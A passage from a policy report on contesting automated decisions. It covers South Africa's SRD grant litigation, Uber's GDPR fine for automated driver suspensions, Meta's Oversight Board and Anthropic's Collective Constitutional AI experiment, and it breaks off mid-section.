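Mmasengwe Seitheiso, a 52-year-old unemployed former municipal worker, let a friend send money to his children through her bank account. The children lived in her town, Westonaria, and had no accounts of their own, so she withdrew the money for them. When she applied for the grant, the agency refused her because it believed she had another source of income, Daily Maverick (2022) reported.

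The agency's standard wording for this is "alternative income source identified". Seitheiso could work out from a reason like that that the deposits had counted against her. She didn't dispute receiving them, but she disputed that the money was hers to live on.

The regulations gave applicants 90 days to appeal online to a tribunal whose members the minister appointed. On appeal, applicants could not submit anything that the agency had not received with the application, and the application form had nowhere to upload extra documents. A letter from Seitheiso's friend would therefore have been useless at both stages, even though it could have supplied the kind of new fact that Freiesleben and colleagues think can overturn a decision.

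Howson and colleagues found that an appeal only reran the same checks. They surveyed 900 people who had missed out on the grant. Of those who had applied, 84 per cent had appealed at least once, but only 5.3 per cent had ever won. One woman whose only money was a child support grant recalled officials telling her that "the computer cannot lie". Another applicant wrote in Daily Maverick about waiting almost a year for an appeal, which failed because of an unemployment insurance record even though the applicant had been out of work since 2019.

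### How many people lost the grant

The government estimated that about 18.3 million people had incomes low enough to qualify. Gaffley reports that the number receiving the grant fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022. Twala also mentions 16 million early beneficiaries, but that figure may include everyone who received the grant at some point. The monthly figures show a smaller fall, from 10.9 million approvals in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. Nearly 16 million people applied in March, according to the Socio-Economic Rights Institute (SERI), whose lawyers represented the organisations in court.

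| Month | Applications | Approvals | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| May 2023 | 14.4 million | 8.4 million | 58% |

The share of applications approved did not change in April 2022, so that month's fall came from fewer people applying rather than from a higher rate of refusal. Some people may have been unable to apply online, and others may have expected to fail the new income test. The automated checks could also have put people off, but the figures don't show how many.

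The income limit had a clearer effect. The April regulations had set it at R350, down from the R595 the agency had used in appeals. In June 2022 the human rights organisation Black Sash sued, and the government settled and raised the limit to R624. Approvals recovered to 8.4 million by May 2023, although the share of applications refused also rose, to 42 per cent.

The survey is the best evidence on what the checks did. The agency gave another source of income as the reason for 71 per cent of refusals, but the researchers judged that only about 24 per cent of respondents had incomes above the limit. They also classified 230 deposits received by people who had failed the bank check. Of these, 51 were money held for someone else, and only 31 were pay for work. The incomes are self-reported, and the researchers deliberately sought out people who had missed payments, so the survey can't be used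 to calculate an error rate for all applicants. The researchers also work for one of the organisations that sued.

Many of these refusals resulted from policy rather than software errors. Officials had decided that every deposit was income, so the program counted every deposit, and a more accurate program would have refused the same people. The databases also contained errors, because people stayed on them after losing a job or finishing a course. In court the organisations cited a 2021 report which estimated that old unemployment data led the agency to reject 35 per cent of eligible claimants.

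The budget is the hardest cause to separate from the others. The regulations capped total payments at the budgeted amount, but the agency never reached the cap. Kelle Howson argues in Daily Maverick's *SRD grant system design has 'ulterior purpose' to exclude people* (2026) that the Treasury set the budget without estimating need, and that officials then added barriers to stay within it. Fewer approvals can then justify a smaller budget. In October 2026 the government reduced the year's allocation from R36.9 billion to R35.6 billion because fewer people than expected were receiving the grant, according to allAfrica's *SRD Grant Extended for Another Year, Minister Announces*.

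### Why organisations could challenge the whole system

The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and #PayTheGrants, which organises working-class communities, filed their case in July 2023. They sued in their own names and in the public interest, so they didn't need to have been refused the grant themselves, whereas someone using the European right to contest an automated decision must be the person it was made about.

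A refused applicant could appeal to the tribunal, but it decided individual cases under the same regulations she objected to. She could in principle go to court. Twala cites an earlier case, Ngalo, about an application the agency had failed to process for two years. But few people who need R370 a month can pay for a constitutional case, and winning on the facts of one refusal would leave the rule in place.

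The organisations could also show a pattern, because they filed statements from 79 people. One was Joleen Sampson, who had received the grant until March 2023, when the system detected an income that she said she did not have. Sampson alone could have shown that the agency had made one mistake, but the agency could not so easily dismiss dozens of similar accounts. Twala noted that the agency had not contradicted the applicants' evidence about the databases.

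The case also forced the government to give reasons. Twala quotes Mazibuko, an earlier ruling in which the Constitutional Court held that a government agency challenged over social and economic rights must explain why its policy is reasonable, including what research it did and which alternatives it considered. This is a demand for justification in the sense used here. The tribunal had no comparable power to question the policy.

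Public-interest cases leave some of the people they affect without their own representation. If the grant grows, people who rely on other public services may lose out, and only the Treasury spoke for them in this case.

### The government's defence

The social development department, the agency and the Treasury argued that the grant was temporary and so didn't need the same procedures as permanent grants. They said that a scheme paying millions of people needed protection against fraud, that bank records were the most reliable evidence of income, and that online applications were quick. They added that people without a smartphone could borrow one from a friend, a relative or their chief.

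The government's strongest argument was about cost. The government was spending R321.6 billion more than it collected, and the Treasury said that leaving loans and gifts out of the definition of income could raise the cost of the grant by as much as R60 billion a year. The money for any increase would have to come from taxes, borrowing or other programmes.

The government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow and said a wider one would address several of the other complaints. But a wider appeal process would help only people who had managed to apply. Twala added that applicants would suffer from the delay between applying and winning an appeal.

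### The January 2025 judgment

Twala held that the grant had the same legal status as other grants, and that income means money people receive regularly from work, business or investments. Financial support counts only if the recipient gets it regularly, benefits from it and has a legal right to it. On this reading, the money Seitheiso passed on to her friend's children would not count.

The judge declared the online-only rule, the database checks and the bank check unconstitutional. He also struck down the cap on payments, the R624 limit and the R370 amount. He opened the appeal to new evidence by deleting the word "not" from the regulation stating that applicants "may not submit" it. He sided with the government on one point, finding it legitimate to ask applicants how much money they had received, provided that the agency then counted only what met his definitions of income and financial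 support.

Twala did not set a new amount for the grant because he thought that was the government's job. He gave the government four months to produce two plans, one for raising the grant and the limit, and one for ending delays in paying people it had already approved. The government had asked for about two years. The orders did not award a grant or back pay to people the system had wrongly refused, so they did less for past victims than the American correction that gave kidney patients their lost waiting time.

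Twala's most contested finding was that officials used the checks to keep eligible people out and save money. He based this partly on what they knew. The agency kept using databases that everyone in court accepted were unreliable, and it had called the bank check a blunt instrument in its own reports. The government budgeted for 10.5 million people while accepting that more than 18.3 million were poor enough to qualify. The Treasury denied that purpose and said the checks were meant to exclude people who weren't entitled to the grant. Twala also held that the checks were unfair and unreasonable whatever their purpose, so the case against them does not depend on this finding.

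### The appeal

In March 2025 Twala allowed the government to appeal because the case was complex and serious, according to GroundUp's *Treasury and SASSA granted leave to appeal ruling on SRD grant*. The government has not had to carry out his orders in the meantime, according to Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026).

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant* reports that the judges repeatedly pressed the government on people who couldn't apply online. The government's lawyers pointed to self-service kiosks, call centres and outreach programmes. They argued that replacing automated checks with human ones for about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis".

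Jason Brickhill, for the organisations, replied that in-person applications would be an extra option for the minority of new applicants who couldn't apply online. That answers the objection to opening the offices, but doesn't explain how the agency would check incomes without the bank and database checks. Howson and colleagues propose relying on what applicants report and auditing a random sample, which would be cheaper than reviewing everyone but would let some false claims through. As a fallback, the organisations had also asked Twala to make the agency ignore the bank check until it had fixed the faults, which would have allowed it to use an improved check later.

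The Treasury told the appeal judges the changes could cost between R93 billion and R139 billion a year, depending on how far the grant and the income limit rose. Brickhill said the organisations wanted modest increases closer to inflation, like the R20 rise in 2024, which cost about R2 billion. He accepted that the government might need to limit the number of recipients, but said it should do so openly by changing who qualifies. People could at least challenge a published limit, whereas those who give up on an online form may never be counted as refusals.

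The court had still not ruled in late November 2026, and about 8 million people were receiving the grant, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. The government had extended the grant to March 2028 and was holding back a permanent income support policy until the judgment.

The agency has added another check while the case continues. On 1 September 2025 it introduced facial recognition to compare applicants with the Home Affairs department's records, according to Daily Maverick's *SRD grant beneficiaries still not receiving funding despite qualifying to do so* (2025). The government also plans to compare recipients with more public records through a new data platform. The agency may therefore be refusing people on other grounds by the time the judges rule on the checks that the organisations challenged in 2023.

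## Uber's driver suspensions and the legal right to contest

The organisations that sued over South Africa's relief grant relied on constitutional duties that bind the state. Uber is a private company, so drivers in Europe who lost their accounts used data protection law instead. In August 2026 their complaint led to an €825 million fine, the second largest so far under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Uber has appealed.

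### How software suspended drivers

Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked how drivers drove and how passengers rated them. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber suspended some drivers on suspicion of fraud, for instance when its systems flagged them for taking needless detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they never meant to complete. Low ratings also led to suspension, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority found that drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently.

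Suppose Karim takes the long way round because the police have closed a bridge. The software might register only an expensive detour and suspend him that evening, and he would earn nothing from Uber until his account was reopened. He could explain the detour with a photograph of the closed bridge, but only if he knew what Uber suspected and could reach someone able to reopen the account.

In France, 171 drivers took their complaints to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. Brahim Ben Ali led them, according to *Uber Fined 825 Million Euros by the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP)* (2026), a press release from PersonalData.IO, the Swiss association that helped them obtain their data. *Automated decisions* (2026), a statement by the French data protection regulator CNIL, dates the complaint to 2020. The case went to the Dutch authority because Uber's European headquarters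 are in Amsterdam. The same complaint had already led to fines of €10 million in 2023, for failing to inform drivers, and €290 million in 2024, for sending their data outside the EU. The drivers waited six years for a decision on the suspensions.

The Dutch authority dated that decision 17 August 2026 and announced it four days later. *When the Algorithm Fires You* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the authority's statement at length. The authority found that software alone had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and low ratings, and had permanently removed those with persistently low ratings. It also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions, but noted that Uber had since stopped both violations. The fine equals about 1.85 per cent of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the legal maximum is 4 per cent.

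Uber calls the fine disproportionate. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. The authority found that Uber had automated them for some drivers with low ratings. Records of who reviewed each case should show which account is correct.

Uber also argues that the practices affected few people, because it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure covers one year out of five and leaves out everyone the software suspended for suspected fraud. The authority hasn't published a total, so outsiders can't easily judge whether the fine is out of proportion.

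The appeal could take years. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), a law firm's note from early November, reports only that Uber has appealed. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* reports that Uber is still fighting the 2023 and 2024 fines as well. It also cites an analysis showing that close to 40 per cent of all GDPR fines by value have been overturned or are being challenged.

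Even if Uber loses, the fine won't repay any driver's lost income. PersonalData.IO is preparing a class action for that purpose.

### Article 22, step by step

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to certain automated decisions. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) set out three conditions for this right to apply: there must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must have legal effects for the person or affect them in a similarly significant way.

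Uber denies that its permanent deactivations were solely automated, saying that people reviewed every one. It defends the suspensions by saying that they were brief, which suggests that they did too little harm to meet the legal threshold but doesn't address whether they were solely automated. This second defence looks weak for a driver who pays rent out of his fares, though an hour's suspension on a quiet night might well fall below the threshold.

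If all three conditions hold, the decision is unlawful unless the company needs it to enter into or carry out a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. A platform could argue that it needs instant suspensions to carry out its contracts honestly, because a fraudulent driver can do a lot of damage in a weekend. That argument would be harder to make for suspending a driver over a rating that has been falling for months, since an employee would have had plenty of time to review it.

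A company that relies on the exception for contracts or consent must still give the driver at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express his point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU requires the same three rights in any national law that authorises automated decisions. Karim needs all three, because an employee who only looked at his route again would see the same detour, much as South African appeals reran the same checks. He also needs a chance to send his photograph, and someone has to be willing to reopen his account because of it.

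The wording of Article 22 had left it unclear whether people had to invoke the right themselves. The CJEU settled this by reading the article as a prohibition in principle, which a company can break even if nobody objects. This matters because many people don't know they can object. In a survey the Dutch authority published in April 2026, nearly two in five residents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

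Of the four questions this report applies to every decision, Article 22 is weakest on who reviews it and what remedy is available. The human who intervenes can be an employee of the company that made the decision. The article sets no deadline for an answer and doesn't specify what a driver must show to win. If the company turns him down, he can complain to a data protection authority or go to court, where he can seek compensation, but by then he may have been out of work for months.

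### What the EU Court's two credit cases added

*OQ v Land Hessen* concerned SCHUFA, a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for details, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose the factors and their weights, calling them a trade secret. It said it only supplied scores and its customers made the decisions.

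That argument could have left her with nobody to ask, because SCHUFA claimed to have decided nothing and the lender, which had made the decision, generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed this gap by holding that producing the score is itself a decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases, so the CJEU did not have to say how often a bank must depart from a score before the score stops counting as the decision. Companies can still argue about less extreme cases.

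In the second case, a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman identified as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her uncreditworthy. Yet according to the CJEU's judgment, the information the agency gave her suggested that her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed her a proper account of the logic involved. The city authorities in Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, saying that the agency had already told her enough, although it had given her no new information.

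A court-appointed expert thought that CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges that produced each value. The agency would also have to list the scores it had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information. In February 2025, the CJEU instead ruled that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in the central passage quoted by datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*. A complicated formula would not satisfy this requirement. Telling the person how much different data would have changed the result might work better, although such statements have the limits that Huang and Grote describe.

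The word "actually" matters because a general description of credit scoring would have been no use to CK, whose problem was that the agency's account didn't match its own result. The court also ruled that a company can't refuse simply by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against hers and decides how much she may see.

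The CJEU linked the explanation to the right to contest, because people need to understand a decision before they can challenge it. This goes further than Article 22, which doesn't mention explanations, although the GDPR's non-binding introductory text does. But few people would persist as long as CK, who had to wait more than five years after winning in Austria to learn what she was entitled to know about a €10 phone contract.

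### How much human involvement is enough?

A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, which gives it an incentive to hire people to approve whatever the software recommends. Uber drivers have tested in the Dutch courts whether such approval is enough.

In the first ruling, in April 2021, an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to reinstate drivers because software alone had dismissed them, as UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) reports. But Uber hadn't appeared in court. IAPP's *Uber should reinstate drivers removed by automated process, court says* quotes the company's complaint that this was a default judgment, "automatic and not considered". That is a fair point, and the ruling contains little information about how Uber's reviewers worked.

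A better test came in April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on four drivers whom Uber had removed for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, software applied dozens of rules to detect fraud, and then two employees on a risk team made the final decision. Uber's protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

The court nevertheless held that the decisions about three of the drivers were solely automated, overturning a lower court on this point. Uber had not explained how the employees influenced the result, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted these drivers or heard their side. Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner* (2023) quotes the court's finding that the employees' review was not "much more than a purely symbolic act". Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before removing the account, and the court accepted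 that a human had really taken part in that decision.

So the company has to show what the employee contributed to a decision, not just that the employee approved it. The interview seems to have persuaded the judges because it could have brought in information that the software didn't have. But it was only evidence of a real review, not proof, since an interviewer could have decided beforehand.

How often employees agree with the software is a poor guide to how well they review its decisions. Imagine a reviewer who handles 300 fraud flags in an eight-hour day, with 96 seconds for each, and confirms 297 of them. If the software is very accurate, 297 may be the right number. But if she sees only the route and the fare, she'll approve Karim's suspension however conscientious she is, because nothing on her screen shows that the bridge was closed. She needs the relevant facts, enough time and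 the power to reject a flag. The Dutch authority's draft guidance from March 2025 similarly said that reviewers must have real authority to overrule the software and must do so when a case calls for it.

Drivers could also use the SCHUFA judgment to argue that a fraud score counts as the decision if employees follow it almost every time, even though someone approves the result. The argument is strained because the CJEU was worried that neither company would be responsible when one produces a score and another acts on it, whereas Uber does both. The court's reasoning about how strongly people rely on a score could still apply.

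Real human review also takes the decision outside Article 22, so the driver loses the right to contest it under that article. The fourth driver in Amsterdam was interviewed and then lost on both Article 22 and the request for information about automated decision-making. A person may need to appeal an unfair human decision just as much as an unfair automated one, but would have to do so under contract or employment law.

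The other three had trouble getting what they had won. According to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023), a court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied with an order to give two drivers information about the decisions. The court told Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. These penalties were owed to the drivers, unlike the regulator's fines.

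### Explanations and complaints under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to their risks, removes one of these difficulties. Article 86 lets a person ask for an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system's output to make a decision that significantly affects her and that she believes harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. This right applies even if the decision isn't solely automated. The organisation must give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

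The high-risk list includes systems for hiring, dismissing and assessing workers and for assigning them tasks, but it might not cover every driver's case. Software that suspends anyone whose rating falls below a fixed number may be too simple to count as AI under the Act, though Article 22 still applies to it. Article 86 also gives no right to have the decision changed, so Karim could learn exactly how the detour counted against him and still be unable to reopen his account.

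Article 85 is about complaints. Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act can complain to the authority that supervises the market for AI systems. This is much wider standing than Article 22 offers. A drivers' union or a worried passenger could use it. The authority must take the complaint into account in its work, but the article doesn't entitle the complainant to a ruling on her case or a remedy. (The Act deals separately with general-purpose models.)

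The EU has postponed the rules for the systems on this high-risk list until 2 December 2027, according to National Law Review. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it depends on them to define which systems are high-risk. A worker who invokes Article 86 before that date may have to argue over whether it applies.

Drivers may get more from the Platform Work Directive, which EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write into national law. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a platform worker's account. The platform must give written reasons and has two weeks to answer a request for review. Karim would therefore get both a human decision and a right to challenge it, whereas Article 22 normally gives him only one or the other.

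Article 22 may become weaker. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it from an individual right into a list of conditions under which organisations may automate decisions. PPC Land points out that the proposed text would let a company use a fully automated decision even where a human could have made it. Under that text, Uber might have found it much easier to defend its suspensions as necessary for its contracts with drivers.

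### Colorado, California and the United Kingdom

Laws elsewhere differ on when a person can ask for reasons and who must give them. In 2026, Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a narrower one before the original took effect. California's privacy regulator has written rules on automated decisions, and the United Kingdom has loosened the version of Article 22 it kept after leaving the EU.

| | Colorado's 2026 law | California's privacy rules | UK's 2025 Act |
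|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A system materially influences an important decision, such as one on work, credit or housing | A system replaces, or substantially replaces, human judgement in such a decision | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement |
| Reasons owed | After a bad outcome, a plain account of the decision and the system's role | Notice beforehand; on request, the logic and how the business used the result | Information about the decision |
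| Reviewer | A human, where commercially reasonable | A human with power to overturn, if the business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out | A human at the organisation, on request |
| Remedy | Corrected data and reconsideration | Opting out, or a successful appeal | A chance to respond and contest |
| Start date | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for systems already in use | 5 February 2026 |

The most important difference is in the first row. In Colorado, it is enough that the system materially influenced the result, so a company can't escape the law just by adding a human at the end. In California, the UK and the EU, much depends on what the human does. California's rules require the person to know how to interpret the system's output, consider it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An employee with 96 seconds and no way of finding out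 about the bridge would have trouble meeting the second requirement.

The UK now lets organisations automate more decisions than the EU does. Unless sensitive data is involved, they can rely on their own legitimate interests instead of a contract, a law or the person's consent. Mills & Reeve stress that this wouldn't have made Uber's old process legal, because organisations must still tell people about automated decisions and let them contest the result before a human.

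Drivers with a legal right to appeal may still find it hard to use. Proposition 22, which California voters approved in 2020, requires ride-hailing companies to offer an appeal to drivers they remove from the app. In April 2026 Rideshare Drivers United, which represents about 20,000 app workers, sued Uber in San Francisco, alleging that the company ignores this requirement. According to Wallace (2026) in *USA*, the group claims that drivers lose their accounts without learning why and have no way to challenge the decision. The French drivers made much the same complaints in 2020.

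### Four ways to design a right to contest

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue that American law should give individuals a right to challenge AI decisions, based on due process. They want this right in addition to rules that make companies test their systems in advance, because even a well-tested system will make wrong decisions about some people. Urban has chaired the board of the agency that wrote California's rules.

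They distinguish four models by whether the law sets out exact steps for a challenge or only a general standard, and whether it gives people only a procedure or also a ground on which they are entitled to win.

American copyright law sets out exact steps for contesting a removal but gives little guidance on the result. If a website removes someone's video after a copyright complaint, she can send a counter-notice, and the site must normally restore the video within 10 to 14 working days unless the complainant goes to court. The site doesn't have to work out who is right. Article 22 also focuses on procedure, but in less detail. It gives people the right to human intervention and to contest the decision, and leaves the company to work out what those involve.

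The other two models also set out grounds on which a challenge can succeed. American law on credit card bills lists the kinds of error a customer can dispute, gives the customer 60 days to do so in writing, and sets deadlines for the card company to investigate and correct its mistakes. Europe's right to be forgotten is more open-ended. A search engine that receives a request to remove a link has to weigh the requester's privacy against the public's interest in finding the page.

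A law that set out exact steps would suit suspended drivers, who lose money with every week of delay. It might require Uber to send the evidence on the day of the suspension, answer an appeal within a week, and reopen the account if the company missed the deadline. But people could abuse these rules, just as they have used copyright complaints to take down material they disliked. A dishonest driver could use automatic reinstatement to keep collecting inflated fares while Uber investigated.

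A better procedure would do little for a driver with a rating of 4.3 if Uber's cut-off were 4.5 (both numbers are invented). If passengers really gave him those ratings, a reviewer who followed Uber's policy would confirm the result. To win, he would need grounds to challenge the policy, such as a rule against dismissing people over ratings that reflect passengers' prejudices. An exact rule is hard to write because no single rating proves prejudice, so a general standard applied by an independent reviewer would probably work better.

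### Letting groups contest

He would also need evidence about other drivers. If passengers tend to give drivers with foreign accents half a star less, nobody can find this in one driver's record, just as a single patient could not have found the fault in Optum's software. In *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* (2024), Kaminski and Gianclaudio Malgieri argue for treating the groups that AI systems affect as rights holders. They propose several forms of a group right to contest AI systems, which would let these groups challenge a system together, beyond just being consulted.

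The GDPR already lets people ask a non-profit organisation to complain for them, as the French drivers did with the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. But the Ligue's power to act came from drivers who had complaints of their own. A group right could let an organisation challenge a rating threshold before anyone lost an account because of it, and ask for the rule to be changed for all drivers, including those too afraid of losing their accounts to complain.

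It would also raise the question of who speaks for the group. A driver with high ratings may be glad to see competitors removed, while one who has lost his account may want the threshold abolished. Neither may belong to the organisation that claims to represent them, and a settlement reached in their name could make it harder for them to sue later. Unions have dealt with similar conflicts by holding elections and letting members vote on agreements, but many platform workers have no union, and people turned down for a loan rarely know one another.

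One practical compromise would let a group challenge the rule while each person kept the right to challenge their own result. An organisation could demand the figures on ratings and accents, and Karim could send in his photograph of the bridge without waiting for the group's case.

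## Meta's Oversight Board and Anthropic's public constitution

Uber's drivers needed data protection law to get anyone outside the company to examine its decisions, but Meta and Anthropic have involved outsiders voluntarily. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, lets users take disputes about posts to an Oversight Board that can overrule the company. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, asked about 1,000 Americans in 2023 to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot before training it.

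### From a removed cartoon to a ruling

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018. At the time, users often didn't know which rule they had supposedly broken or how to appeal, according to the Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*. The Board chose its first cases in October 2020.

In 2022, Meta's Oversight Board decided a case over a cartoon about police violence in Colombia, which a user had posted on Facebook in September 2020. A Meta reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images. Software that deletes copies of anything in the bank removed the post in January 2022.

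The user appealed to Meta without success and then went to the Board. The Oversight Board's *Improving how Meta treats people and communities around the world* (2024) says that people must exhaust Meta's appeals first, though Meta can also refer cases. The Board picks the cases it considers most challenging and examines whether Meta followed its own policies, values and human rights commitments. Anyone can send in comments.

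The Board ruled for the user and disclosed that 215 people had appealed against removals of the same cartoon. Of those appeals, 98 per cent had succeeded, yet Meta left the cartoon in its image bank until the Board took up the case. Each successful appeal restored one post while the software went on deleting others. Aisha's bank would do the same if it corrected her file but kept using a faulty formula.

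Meta must carry out the Board's decision on a post unless doing so could break the law. The Board's advice about the image bank was not binding, and Meta only had to reply within 60 days. Meta took the advice and set up a team to manage the banks and a way to detect when they start to catch large numbers of innocent posts.

Users can also challenge posts that Meta leaves up. One user objected to an Instagram comment mocking a person in a wheelchair, and the Board overturned Meta's decision to allow it. In September 2026 the Board ordered Meta to remove a fake video of a British local politician because it contained hate speech against refugees, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*.

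Until recently the Board could not review account bans, the penalty that Uber's drivers complained about. Its first decision on one came in 2026 and is listed in the Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*. The account's owner had posted severe threats against a journalist, but the Board still raised due process concerns about how Meta disables accounts.

### Who appoints and pays the Board

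Under the Board's charter, Facebook picked the first co-chairs and worked with them to choose the other founding members. Since then a committee of the Board has selected candidates, and the trustees of a separate trust have formally appointed them. The Board has 21 members, who serve fixed terms.

Meta pays for the Board through the trust and can't take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a ruling, but it can decline to give more. The trust therefore protects individual rulings better than the Board's future. In 2024 Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, and in May 2026 it added $13 million to keep the Board running through 2028, according to CNA's *Meta commits $13 million in additional funding for oversight board until 2028*. A month earlier, the newsletter Platformer had reported that Meta was thinking of abandoning the Board, according to Social Media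 Today's *Meta reaffirms funding for Oversight Board*.

### A few rulings from millions of complaints

In 2021, the Board's first full year, users sent it more than a million appeals. It decided 20 cases and overturned Meta's decision in 14. Its caseload is still small, judging by a 2026 decision numbered 31 for that year. In February 2024 alone, Meta received more than 7 million appeals about posts it had removed under its hateful conduct rules.

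The 14 reversals show that the Board is willing to rule against the company that funds it. They don't mean that Meta gets 70 per cent of its decisions wrong, because the Board looks for difficult cases.

EU law also lets European users take disputes with platforms to independent bodies such as Appeals Centre Europe, which received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59 per cent of the cases where it could see the content. It handles far more individual complaints than the Board does, but its decisions don't bind the platforms.

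The Board influences Meta's rules mainly through its recommendations. Turner (2026), in *H2 2025 Report on the Oversight Board*, counts 326 that Meta had answered by the end of 2025. The Board's five-year report gives the share implemented as 75 per cent. The Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report Highlights Board's Impact in the Year of Elections* gives almost the same figure, 74 per cent of 317, but includes recommendations still in progress and things Meta said it was already doing, so the share that led to a finished change is probably lower.

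Some of those changes affected many people. During the 2022 protests in Iran, Meta was removing posts with a slogan against the country's Supreme Leader that can mean either "death to Khamenei" or "down with Khamenei". The Board argued that protesters were using it as political rhetoric, and Meta began to allow it. The number of Instagram posts containing the slogan then rose by 29 per cent across the same accounts, pages and groups.

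Another recommendation led Meta to let users explain a post when they appeal, for instance by saying they quoted a slur to condemn it. Of those who appealed hateful conduct removals in February 2024, 80 per cent added an explanation, an option South Africa's grant applicants did not have.

### How 1,000 Americans wrote rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic trained Claude with Constitutional AI, a method that relies on a written list of principles called a constitution. An AI model compares two possible answers to a prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle, and the chatbot learns from those choices. Anthropic's employees drew up the constitution. The company acknowledged in *Collective Constitutional AI* that this gave developers an outsized role in choosing the model's values.

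Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, therefore tried asking the public. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 adults to match the American population by age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had not recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had been confused and submitted off-topic statements. This made the answers more usable but excluded people who had paid AI no attention, even though it might change their lives.

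Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The organisers supplied 21 example statements. Participants had to vote on 30 statements before proposing one. In total, they contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers then removed duplicates, nonsense, offensive remarks and anything they considered irrelevant, which left 275 statements.

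To choose among these, they divided the voters into two groups according to how they had voted, and scored each statement as follows:

score = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 95 per cent of the larger group and 50 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement, about 79 per cent of all voters support it, given the sizes of the two groups, but it scores 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. A statement supported by 86 per cent of each group scores 0.74. The cut-off was 0.723, so only the second statement would become a rule.

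*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still involves a kind of majority rule. The scoring partly addresses this objection. Since neither share can exceed 1, a statement needed support from at least 72.3 per cent of each group, so the smaller group could block it. But the method protects only people who vote alike on many questions. Disabled people, for example, could not block a rule that harmed them if they were spread across both groups.

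The organisers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution. This cut-off had no special justification. They combined similar statements and rewrote them as instructions for training. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The finished public constitution had 75 principles, according to Anthropic (2023). About half of its ideas also appeared in the company's version, but the public put more weight on objectivity and on making answers accessible to people with disabilities. One statement put the common good above individual rights and another put individual liberty first, but neither won enough support in both groups.

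### Testing the public's model

Anthropic trained two small models that were identical except that one used the public's constitution and the other used Anthropic's. They scored about the same on tests of knowledge (72.3 and 72.4 per cent) and mathematics (85.6 and 85.2 per cent). People who chatted with both found them about equally helpful and harmless.

The clearest difference was in a test of whether a model falls back on social stereotypes when a question doesn't contain enough information to answer. The public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability. It was also more willing to give factual answers to some controversial questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

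None of the tests measured how faithfully either model followed its constitution. Anthropic also trained both models on the same prompts, which it later called a likely mistake because some of the public's principles may have had little to do with those prompts. A participant who voted for a rule about accessibility could see it in the published constitution but could not tell how much it had changed the model.

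### What Anthropic and OpenAI did next

The experiment had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In March 2024 the company announced that it had taken a principle on disability rights from the experiment and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

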